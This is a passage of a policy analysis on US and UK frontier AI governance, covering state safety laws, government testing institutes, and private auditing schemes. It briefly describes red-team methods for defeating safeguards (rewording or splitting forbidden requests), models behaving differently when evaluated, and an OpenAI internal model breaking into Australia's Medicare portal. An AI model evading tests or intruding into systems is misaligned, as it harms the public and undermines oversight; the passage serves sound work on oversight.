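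Some of these changes make sense as responses to a lack of expertise. To enforce a ban on "unreasonable risk", the Attorney General and eventually a court would have had to decide how dangerous a particular model was, when researchers doubted that their own tests measured this. Deciding whether a company followed its published plan is much easier. California's working group also gave the state a chance to collect evidence before it tried again. Hochul's complaint about specificity is harder to assess. The final law has clearer definitions and deadlines, but it is hardly more specific about what matters most, the safety thresholds, which it leaves companies to choose.

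Other changes look more political. The version of RAISE that passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law cut these by 90%, which ignorance about AI can't explain. SB 53 applies only to very large models, as SB 1047 did, so it doesn't answer Newsom's stated objection to the earlier bill. OpenAI and Meta had publicly opposed SB 1047, and the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presents the new law as a way to promote innovation as well as safety. The National Law Review notes that Hochul signed RAISE days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws.

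This evidence doesn't prove that a company or the White House obtained a particular amendment. New York may have matched California's law to spare developers from writing two sets of documents. Industry pressure alone also doesn't explain the new office, which gives New York more capacity to supervise developers than California has.

### What an official can find wrong

Suppose a developer's framework promises extra safeguards if a model enables at least half of a group of novices to complete a laboratory task. An official can easily check that the framework contains a threshold. If the developer releases a model without the safeguards and she learns that 60% of the novices succeeded, she has a good case that it broke its own plan. But if she believes the threshold should have been 10%, SB 53 gives her no grounds to object. She may also suspect that the testers gave up too early. To show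 this, she would need to understand the experiment and see its records, which the law gives state officials no express right to inspect.

Vague promises are even harder to enforce. A company that promises twenty tests and runs nineteen has broken its framework, while one that promises "appropriate testing" and runs five probably hasn't. The law therefore gives companies some reason to promise less. The ban on materially false or misleading statements helps a little, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

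American food regulators had a similar problem, despite having much better access. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat and poultry plant it oversaw, but Coglianese and Lazer report that they could only judge whether a plant was carrying out its plan, not whether the plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations at 44 of them, including 42 with incomplete hazard analyses. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said it could take up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

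The system may still have made food safer. The prevalence of *Salmonella* fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the type of meat. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these are before-and-after comparisons, so other factors could have contributed. The department also ran its own tests for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, with limits that plants had to meet. California has no equivalent test for catastrophic AI risk, so its officials would find it much harder to notice that a plan wasn't working.

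More disclosure might not solve this. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure works when a company is merely keeping secrets, but becomes ineffective when a system behaves differently under evaluation and overseers can't assess it independently. He presents this as a hypothesis because he was the only person rating the six existing AI governance arrangements he compared. He didn't test whether it applies to SB 53, but it seems relevant to any law that relies on companies' summaries of their own tests.

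Official evidence on compliance will take time to appear. There is no official count yet of the incidents California's developers have reported. The state's first annual summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are due from 1 January 2027, and the individual reports are exempt from its public records law. New York's duties also begin on 1 January 2027, and its first report is due a year later. Even when official counts are available, a low number could mean that little went wrong, that companies failed to report, or that the legal definition of an incident excluded most of what happened.

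### Is this self-regulation?

Critics can reasonably object that these laws amount to little more than self-regulation, because the company chooses the standard, runs most of the tests and interprets the results. They can also reasonably question what SB 53 added, since California's legislators found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

The best defense of the law is that it turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty. A company that ignored a voluntary framework mainly risked its reputation. Now the Attorney General can sue it, and it must publicly disclose and explain any decision to weaken its framework. The state also needs less expertise to enforce such a duty. A lawyer who couldn't design a test for dangerous biological knowledge can still establish that a company promised to run one and didn't. This defense works well for precise promises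 but has little force when a company has deliberately kept its promises vague.

Supporters can also argue that the laws will help the state learn to write better rules. Officials will be able to compare several companies' frameworks, see where one is much weaker than the others, and learn from incidents. Schuett and colleagues recommend a similar approach, but with close oversight from the start. New York is better placed to benefit because its office could require every company to adopt a practice that works at one of them.

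How much either state learns will depend on what the documents contain and whether the state employs people who can understand them. California's SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions for five years, but it doesn't expressly entitle any official to read them.

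## Government institutes that test AI models

Governments need people who can judge companies' safety plans, but few civil servants have trained a frontier model or tried to make one behave unsafely. Several governments have therefore set up specialist bodies since 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for dangerous capabilities. The EU's AI Office can test models too, but it is mainly a regulator.

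Testing is partly a way for officials to learn. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance (Winter and Bullock, 2026), points out that agencies gain experience in designing tests and handling companies' secrets when they evaluate models. The agencies would need this experience if legislators later gave them binding powers.

| | AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Commerce Department | European Commission |
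| Access to models | By agreement with developers, including before release | By agreement with developers | Can demand documents, and can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient |
| Power to punish developers | None | None | The Commission can fine them |

The two institutes with early access to models have no power over the companies that make them. The AI Security Institute describes its access to developers' methods as "privileged", but a company could presumably withdraw that access. The AI Office doesn't depend on companies' goodwill in the same way, but EU officials tend to start with developers' documents, because the EU's code of practice for these models mainly requires developers to write reports and send some to the office.

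CAISI's position is the weakest of the three. Its many tasks include managing voluntary agreements with developers, testing foreign models and, in theory, coordinating other agencies on AI risks. According to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, no statute sets out any of these responsibilities, and nobody in government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI.

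### Staff and pay

Winter and Bullock note that private companies can pay AI specialists many times what a government can, in some cases orders of magnitude more. Britain partly makes up the difference with an allowance on top of base salary. A 2025 AISI job advertisement, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, offered £145,000 at the top level, made up of a base salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230. The allowance roughly doubles the base salary, but the total is still far below what a leading developer might offer. The post sits outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital staff. It also required security clearance, for which applicants needed at least two years' residence in the UK.

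AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has led teams at leading AI companies. Two successive British governments have treated hiring researchers from frontier developers as a measure of the institute's performance. CAISI is much smaller, but it employs Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Transformer reports that many regard CAISI's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

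In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top science and technology official, told a House committee that government needed to attract talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. These specialists would leave industry for a few years and then go back. They would bring up-to-date knowledge, which matters when methods change every few months. But the institute would lose their experience when they left, and an evaluator who hopes to return to a developer may be reluctant to antagonise it. That would be a mild form of regulatory capture, which is hard to avoid entirely when almost everyone with the relevant skills has worked in the industry.

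Winter and Bullock suggest a "reserve corps" of private experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency. They also suggest changing the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and some other bodies, so that agencies could also borrow from companies. They advise the EU to speed up hiring and resist political pressure to recruit proportionally from every member state. Recruiting by nationality is difficult when only a few hundred people in the world have the skill an office needs.

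The AI Office's scientific panel avoids some of these problems because its 60 outside scientists don't have to give up their careers to join. But an advisory panel can't replace employees who can run tests at short notice.

### How much more Britain spends

Published estimates of how much larger the British AISI's budget is than the American CAISI's differ. Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. In November 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put it at about eight times, and Winter and Bullock's figure, from April, was roughly ten times.

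Most of the difference comes from the American side. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, and AP used this figure. Transformer also counted a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The loan covers two years, so it adds $5 million a year and brings the total to about $15 million. AISI gives its own funding as £66 million a year. At an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, this is about $88 million, and the ratios are

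88 ÷ 15 ≈ 5.9

88 ÷ 10 = 8.8

The first result matches Transformer's. The second is a little higher than AP's figure, which would fit a British budget of about $80 million. AP may have used a different exchange rate or an older budget, or rounded down. Winter and Bullock's ratio is plausible as a generous rounding of 8.8.

Transformer's ratio is better for comparing what the two institutes can spend this year. AP's is better for comparing what each country has committed to, because the loan will run out and CAISI's regular funding, according to FedScoop, was the same in 2026 as in the previous two fiscal years. Neither ratio includes AISI's priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources, which may be as valuable to a testing institute as cash.

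Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. AISI has almost six times the funding, so it has somewhat less than twice as much to spend per employee.

### How a government evaluation works

Before an evaluation, the institute and the developer agree on which version of the model the testers will see, how long they will have access, and what they may publish. The developer then gives them access before release. AISI works this way with several leading companies, and CAISI has had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

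Testers want to find out what the model could do without safeguards and how well its safeguards hold up. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running separate programs that block suspicious questions or answers. They make the model's abilities harder to measure, because a refusal looks much the same whether or not the model could have done the task. To measure those abilities, testers need a version with the safeguards reduced or switched off, which only the developer can readily supply.

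Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model can break into a company's computer network. It builds a simulated network, gives the model a goal and a fixed amount of computing time, and lets it try 20 times. The model refuses every time with its safeguards on, but succeeds in 6 of 20 runs (30%) with them off. The 30% figure is only a very rough guide to what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards or stole the weights, because with 20 runs the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 54%.

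Even 20 failures would not be very reassuring. If the runs are independent and the true success rate is *p*, the chance of failing *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest success rate that would still produce 20 straight failures at least 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The model might therefore succeed in about one attempt in seven, and the testers could easily have missed this. They would need about 300 runs to bring this upper limit down to 1%, so an institute's budget affects how confident it can be in a reassuring result. More runs will not help if the simulated network is unrealistic, or if the model recognises the test and behaves differently.

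Testers also have to read the steps a model took to reach its answer. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of AI agents, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods would check only whether it had booked the right flight, but the agent might have made a serious mistake along the way. For an agent with access to a government's computers, such mistakes could be the main danger.

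To answer the second question, the testers turn the safeguards back on and try to defeat them, for example by rewording a forbidden request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. If they succeed, they tell the developer, who can fix the weakness before release. The fix also needs testing, since it may leave a similar weakness in place.

The institutes send their results to the developer and to their own government, and developers publish some of the results in the document they release about a new model. In 2026 OpenAI published such results for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic did so for Mythos and Fable, two of its most capable models. According to Transformer, these documents list multiple vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is decent evidence that AISI's testers are skilled and that developers take their findings seriously. It is weaker evidence against CAISI, which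 may have reported problems privately.

After that, the developer decides whether to fix a problem, delay the release or go ahead anyway. AISI can warn ministers and work with the National Cyber Security Centre on defences, but it can't stop a release. In the United States, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Mythos and Fable, but CAISI's tests seem to have had little effect on that decision. Only the AI Office could evaluate a model itself and then take legal measures against the company.

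An institute that tests models only shortly before release also misses what happens earlier. The OpenAI model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal model still in training, so a government tester who saw only nearly finished models would not have seen it. To cover that period, an institute would need access during training, or at least a prompt report when something went wrong.

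### CAISI in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns was a respected former Anthropic researcher, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST director Arvind Raman then became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He still held both jobs in November.

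During the same months, much of CAISI's work disappeared from public view. In May the Commerce Department deleted without explanation a section of its website about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Two sources told Transformer that the testing continued.

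The centre also changed its name for the second time. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration first replaced "safety" with "standards and innovation". By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news website The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, however, two former government officials told AP that the White House connection was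 informal, so the centre was still officially part of the Commerce Department.

### Independence or influence

Critics of this arrangement worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry, or use them politically. Burns's removal makes that worry hard to dismiss. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and pushes aside issues such as privacy and consumer protection.

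The other view is that CAISI had little influence to lose. The people who influenced the government's decision to restrict Mythos and Fable were mostly presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities involved, but others made the decision. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the people who decide AI policy. The change might also bring the centre more money. Kratsios had told Congress in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources".

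Both views could be right, because the officials could gain influence over decisions while losing some freedom to report bad news. AISI is also close to political leaders, so closeness isn't necessarily the problem. AISI sits inside a ministry, Leung also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. But it publishes much of its research and some of its testing tools, so outsiders can check at least part of its work. CAISI lost this outside check in June, several months before the reports about the White House. While its assessments stay secret, nobody outside government can tell whether the new arrangement has changed them.

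A statute would give CAISI some protection. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bipartisan bill that a House committee approved unanimously in June, would write the centre's existing role into law and provide $20 million a year. It also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. Some legislators have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War departments, partly because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth, which may conflict with safety. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million a year. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for that amount and then withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer, citing people familiar with the talks, attributes the withdrawal to a procedural rule that capped the amount at $20 million.

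The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish and perhaps easier to recruit for, but would leave its authority over developers much the same. Even with $100 million, CAISI could not force anyone to act on its findings.

### Britain's institute without a law

Britain's AISI has shown that a testing institute can be useful without legal powers. Other parts of the government use its findings, and American companies let it test their models although Britain can't easily compel them to. In return, the companies get skilled testing and probably some credibility. The arrangement works as long as both sides benefit.

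AISI's access to models could fail when it matters most, because a developer that suspects its new model is dangerous but badly wants to release it has more reason than usual to limit what testers see. The UK government has long promised legislation for the most powerful models, which could give AISI's access a legal basis, but it had not introduced a frontier AI bill by September 2026. In October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

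There is a reasonable case for keeping AISI out of enforcement even if such a bill passes. Companies may speak more freely to researchers than to inspectors who can fine them, so they would probably tell AISI less if it became a regulator. Parliament could guarantee AISI's access and give another agency the power to act on AISI's findings. The two bodies would then have to share information well, which CAISI and the rest of the US government have not always done.

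### Build capacity first?

Governments that lack the expertise to write good rules can acquire it before writing strict ones. Winter and Bullock call their version of this "radical optionality". Governments would hold off on measures such as licensing AI models while spending very heavily on the staff, information and legal tools they might need later.

The argument rests on four assumptions. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, might arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to control it. Its military importance means it will need some government oversight. It takes years to build institutions that can provide that oversight. If all four are true, a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will have to act without the people it needs, and may well write rules that are harsh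 and ineffective.

Strict rules written too early can fail as well. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping and became mostly obsolete almost at once because of the personal computer. They add that governments often find it hard to change how they regulate something once they have chosen an approach. In the meantime, Winter and Bullock would accept lighter measures, including reporting duties, whistleblower protections and transparency laws like California's.

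They argue that a policy would be worth its cost even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money. This follows fairly easily if the stakes are as high as they believe, but a more modest calculation also works. If CAISI received $100 million a year and had only a 5% chance of preventing any harm with it, the spending would break even if the harm came to

$100 million ÷ 0.05 = $2 billion

This is only twice the property damage at which California's SB 53 starts to speak of catastrophic risk.

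One objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that gathering information and testing models are hard to abuse, and that elected leaders can keep agencies in check, in America through oversight by Congress and the White House. CAISI's experience makes the second point less convincing, because such oversight can also weaken the capacity that Winter and Bullock want to build. The White House removed a director within days, and the administration stopped the centre's publications.

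A more fundamental objection is that governments may lose the chance to act while they are still preparing. Barnett makes this case in detail, though not as a direct reply to Winter and Bullock. A model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train may need only a few to run. If its developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them, people can copy them, and no one can reliably prove that every copy is gone. Even if an institute then measured the danger accurately, the government would be unable to withdraw the model.

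Barnett also doubts that governments will get a clear warning. Nobody knows in advance how many untracked chips would be too many, or which capability would make a model too dangerous to contain. So he wants governments to act before the evidence is conclusive, by locating existing AI chips, requiring new ones to report their location, and keeping chip production concentrated in a few places.

The two sides agree on several points. Barnett isn't asking for an immediate halt, and like Winter and Bullock he wants governments to keep their options open, including through reporting duties and whistleblower protection. Winter and Bullock accept that strict regulation may become necessary. They and Barnett mainly disagree about how much a government must do now to keep its options open. Winter and Bullock think governments mostly need competent officials, good information and flexible legal powers,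 and that the burden on companies should be negligible. Barnett thinks governments also need physical control over the hardware, which would burden companies more and eventually require cooperation between the United States and China.

Building capacity first makes sense if testers would see a dangerous capability coming. But current tests may miss the danger, so a government can't count on them for a warning, which gives Barnett's side some support. It would probably be wise to start early on precautions that become impossible later, such as protecting model weights from theft and tracking chips, and to leave detailed testing rules until officials know enough to write them.

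Winter and Bullock also argue that their approach is the politically realistic one, and building capacity has unusually broad support. OpenAI, Anthropic and members of both parties in Congress have called for a larger role for CAISI. CAISI's regular budget was still $10 million a year in November 2026.

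## Private auditors in place of government inspectors

Governments that struggle to hire AI specialists can also rely on private firms to check developers' safety practices. Shareholders already depend on private accountants in this way, and National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies routinely use independent auditors. In 2026, California, Illinois and the White House all turned to private auditors for AI. California calls a private body that it recognises as competent to do this work an independent verification organization (IVO).

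### Regulatory markets

The most ambitious version of this idea is in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The paper proposes that governments set the outcome they want and license private regulators to achieve it. Developers would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed firm of their choice. That firm would write the detailed requirements and monitor its clients. The government would monitor the firm and could withdraw its licence if it fell short.

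Suppose a government allowed self-driving cars to cause at most one death per 200 million miles. One private regulator might require particular sensors, while another might collect data from every car and order changes when near misses increased. Car companies would hire whichever regulator cost them less. Officials would count the deaths, which wouldn't require them to know much about sensors.

Under this proposal the government chooses the outcome, whereas in self-regulation the company does. The proposal also goes further than ordinary auditing, in which the auditor checks a company against rules someone else wrote. Hadfield and Clark hoped that a market would attract money and talent to regulation. A private regulator could pay salaries that no civil service would allow and replace an obsolete test within weeks.

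Developers could hire whichever regulator is most lenient. The proposal relies on government oversight to prevent this, and Hadfield and Clark acknowledge in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that their model won't work in all circumstances. They also mention that Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who had long favoured leaving AI regulation to industry, came to support a regulatory market in AI testing companies. His support might mean that the idea is a workable compromise, or that people in the industry expect it to be lenient.

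### What the state still has to know

To oversee private regulators, officials need to notice when one of them is failing. With cars they could count deaths, but catastrophes are too rare for this. Imagine five developers that each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year under a lax regulator, and a 0.1% chance under a strict one. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is

lax regulator: 0.99²⁵ ≈ 78%

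strict regulator: 0.999²⁵ ≈ 98%

The most likely record is a clean one in both cases, although one regulator tolerates ten times as much risk as the other.

Officials would therefore have to judge the private regulators' methods, or measure events more common than catastrophes, such as skilled testers getting past a model's safeguards. Either task requires people who understand evaluations, though fewer than a state would need to inspect every developer itself.

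Licensing private auditors also saves less supervision in AI than in other industries. A food regulator could supervise a few dozen auditing firms instead of thousands of plants. There are only a handful of large frontier AI developers, so a state might end up supervising about as many auditors as developers, and it would benefit mostly from the auditors' skill.

### The schemes of 2026

Governor Newsom signed two California bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a process for designating IVOs (CalMatters, 2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

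Illinois had already gone further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which was the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary commitment that President Trump signed on 29 September with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord's four layers of control: internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and an independent committee of the company's board.

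| | California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Illinois (SB 315) | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | No | Yes, every year from 1 January 2028 | No, but the signatories promised one |
| Who picks the auditor? | The developer, if it wants one; the state decides who counts as an IVO | The developer | The company |
| Who pays? | The developer may, at market rates that don't depend on the result | The developer | The company |
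| What does the auditor check? | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance with the law's safety framework requirements | Whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
| Who sees the result? | The client; the state receives a yearly report on the IVO's methods and funding | The state, and the public in redacted form | The board committee |
| What follows a failure? | Nothing automatic; a court may consider the audit in a lawsuit | The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | The board committee must ensure a remedy; there is no legal penalty |

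All three borrow the idea of private auditors from Hadfield and Clark's proposal, but the government doesn't set the required outcome in any of them. An Illinois auditor works mainly from a safety framework that the developer wrote. The auditor can determine whether the developer kept its promises but, like a California official, has no clear basis for objecting that those promises were too weak. The Accord is looser still, because its phrase "as intended" presumably means as the company intended.

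### Illinois: a compulsory audit

Illinois Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Most of the law follows the California and New York laws on safety frameworks. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a developer that first qualifies as large after the audits begin has 90 days before the audit requirement applies to it.

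The auditor must be independent and suitably experienced. The developer must give the auditor all the materials it needs, and the auditor must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026). Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, adds in a summary of the law that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, which presumably means shares and similar stakes rather than the audit fee. According to the same summary, the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

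This gives Illinois a yearly account of compliance from someone other than the company, which California and New York lack. The attorney general could use it to show that a developer had skipped a promised test, if the auditor had recorded the omission.

A federal regime could eventually take over. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, SB 315 requires state officials to list any federal audit rules that are at least as strict as its own, so that developers can comply with those instead. No such federal rules exist yet. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by two members of Congress, would put CAISI in charge of licensing and overseeing IVOs. Large developers would have to retain a licensed auditor but, as Transformer notes, wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. Virginia has only asked its officials to study whether an IVO system is feasible.

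### California: recognised auditors without a duty to hire them

SB 813 started out much closer to a regulatory market. In early 2025 the bill would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and these bodies could have withdrawn a certificate from a model that no longer met their requirements. The certificate would have given the developer a defence in court if the model injured someone. Legislators soon weakened this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. By January 2026 they had removed the presumption too.

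The legal protection was the main reason for a developer to volunteer, but it was risky because a lenient auditor's certificate would have protected the developer as well as a strict auditor's, and probably cost less. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, so a court can ask how good the audit was.

The legislators also changed what an auditor does. An earlier definition, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, covered audits of whether a model itself complied with state law and assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The final definition covers audits of a company's internal controls. Internal controls are easier to check, but a company with excellent procedures can still have a dangerous model.

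The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists a group called Fathom as the bill's source, meaning the organisation that proposed it to the legislature.

The state's Government Operations Agency now has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO for misrepresentation, poor documentation or cybersecurity lapses. The agency will need some expertise to do this, and SB 813 directs it to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, who know the subject well but have an obvious interest in what the criteria say.

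California may therefore have a list of recognised auditors just as Illinois starts to require audits. A developer could reasonably hire a California IVO to meet the Illinois requirement, which would give SB 813 a practical effect that its terms don't guarantee.

### The White House Accord

The Accord has the earliest dates. After officials met the companies on 3 December 2026, the White House announced that each would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

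The companies will thus hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls that the auditors are supposed to assess, and a year before California has to say who is qualified. This order may be reasonable, since a good auditor could help improve the controls, but an auditor who helps design a control will later be judging her own work.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes much of the Accord but observes that the companies choose their own auditors, who don't need a licence. He suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might act against a company that broke its public promise. That would give the Accord some legal force, but the commission would first have to learn that the company had broken its promise, and the Accord doesn't require anyone to publish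 an audit.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development. Companies usually need legal protection to agree on safety standards with their competitors, and a voluntary document can't provide it.

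### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how auditors behave when clients choose and pay them comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's environmental regulator. Many plants already had to hire an approved private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator.

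That system worked badly. Auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits, whatever the plants were emitting. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

Duflo and colleagues randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system, which assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

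Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditing firms worked for plants in both groups at once, and they reported more honestly under the new rules than under the old ones. Evidently the auditors already knew how to measure pollution but had a financial incentive under the old rules to misreport it.

The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, this would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, which makes sense because Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The changes to auditing were tested as a package, so the trial can't cleanly show how much each one contributed.

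### What the AI schemes adopt

The audit schemes in California, Illinois and the Accord adopt almost nothing from the Gujarat package. In all three, the developer picks its auditor, and no central fund pays the fee. None of them provides for routine back-checks or pays auditors more for accuracy.

SB 813 comes closest with its ban on payments that depend on the result. The ban is sensible but probably wouldn't have fixed Gujarat's problem on its own, because an auditor who knows that an unfavourable report will lose her next year's contract has a reason to write a favourable one even without a bonus. SB 813's procedures for suspending dishonest auditors could help, but someone has to discover the dishonesty first, which in Gujarat took a second set of measurements.

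A simple model shows why this matters in AI. Suppose an auditor has *n* clients who pay equal fees. An honest but damaging report costs it one client, while a dishonest report costs it all of them if anyone finds out. If *q* is the chance of discovery, an auditor that cares only about money will be honest when

*q* × *n* > 1, or *q* > 1/*n*

An accounting firm with 1,000 clients would be honest if the chance of its dishonesty being discovered were above 0.1%, but an AI auditor with two clients would be honest only if that chance were above 50%. Real auditors also care about their reputations and may care about the truth, but each customer has unusual power in a market with so few. Assigning auditors at random removes this problem because an auditor's report no longer affects who hires it next.

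### How far the Gujarat result carries over

AI auditors have much the same conflict of interest as pollution auditors, so there is good reason to expect them to feel the same pressure. The remedies are harder to transfer. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions twice and expect similar numbers, but no instrument measures catastrophic risk, so a bonus for matching the state's back-check might reward auditors for sharing the state's assumptions.

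Many parts of an AI audit are nonetheless repeatable. A second team could confirm that the developer ran the tests it promised and used the safeguards it described, or run some of the tests again. Suppose an auditor misreports 5 of 50 tests, and a government institute repeats 10 chosen at random. The chance that it picks at least one of the false results is

1 − (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 69%

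The institute would need the same version of the model and would have to allow for chance differences between runs. This is still a manageable job for a body like CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute, and much smaller than auditing every developer.

The trial also depended on a regulator that could punish polluters. Plants had a reason to clean up when auditors reported honestly, because the state might act on the reports. An Illinois audit could have a similar effect if the fines are large enough. Under the Accord, an honest auditor would report to the board of the company that hired it.

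### Too few auditors, and access on the developer's terms

Gujarat had enough qualified auditors to assign them at random. There may be too few qualified AI auditors to do the same, and a developer may not want an auditor who has just worked for its competitor. Choosing at random between two or three firms would still weaken the link between a favourable report and the next contract, but this wouldn't be possible if only one firm were available.

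Private bodies can recruit these people more easily than governments because they can offer salaries closer to a developer's and don't have to follow civil service pay scales or wait for a legislature to approve a budget. This is a strong argument for private auditors, given how little Congress spends on CAISI. But they recruit from the same small group of specialists as government institutes and developers, so in the short run some of their hires will come from the institutes that might otherwise have checked the auditors' work. Higher pay should eventually attract more people into the field. Engineers from other developers could also help with audits, much as nuclear operators inspect each other's plants.

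An auditor also needs access, and developers control most of it. Illinois requires developers to hand over all necessary materials, which helps, although a developer could use its security rules to slow down an inconvenient request. SB 813 gives IVOs no right of access. In a declaration in Paris in November 2026, ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to permit what BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* calls "some independent testing". Google and Meta had not signed.

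An auditor with full access may still be unable to review everything. Few auditors have the resources for a search as large as the one OpenAI ran after the Medicare portal breach, so they would have to sample the records or trust the company's own search. Sampling is reasonable if the auditor chooses the sample.

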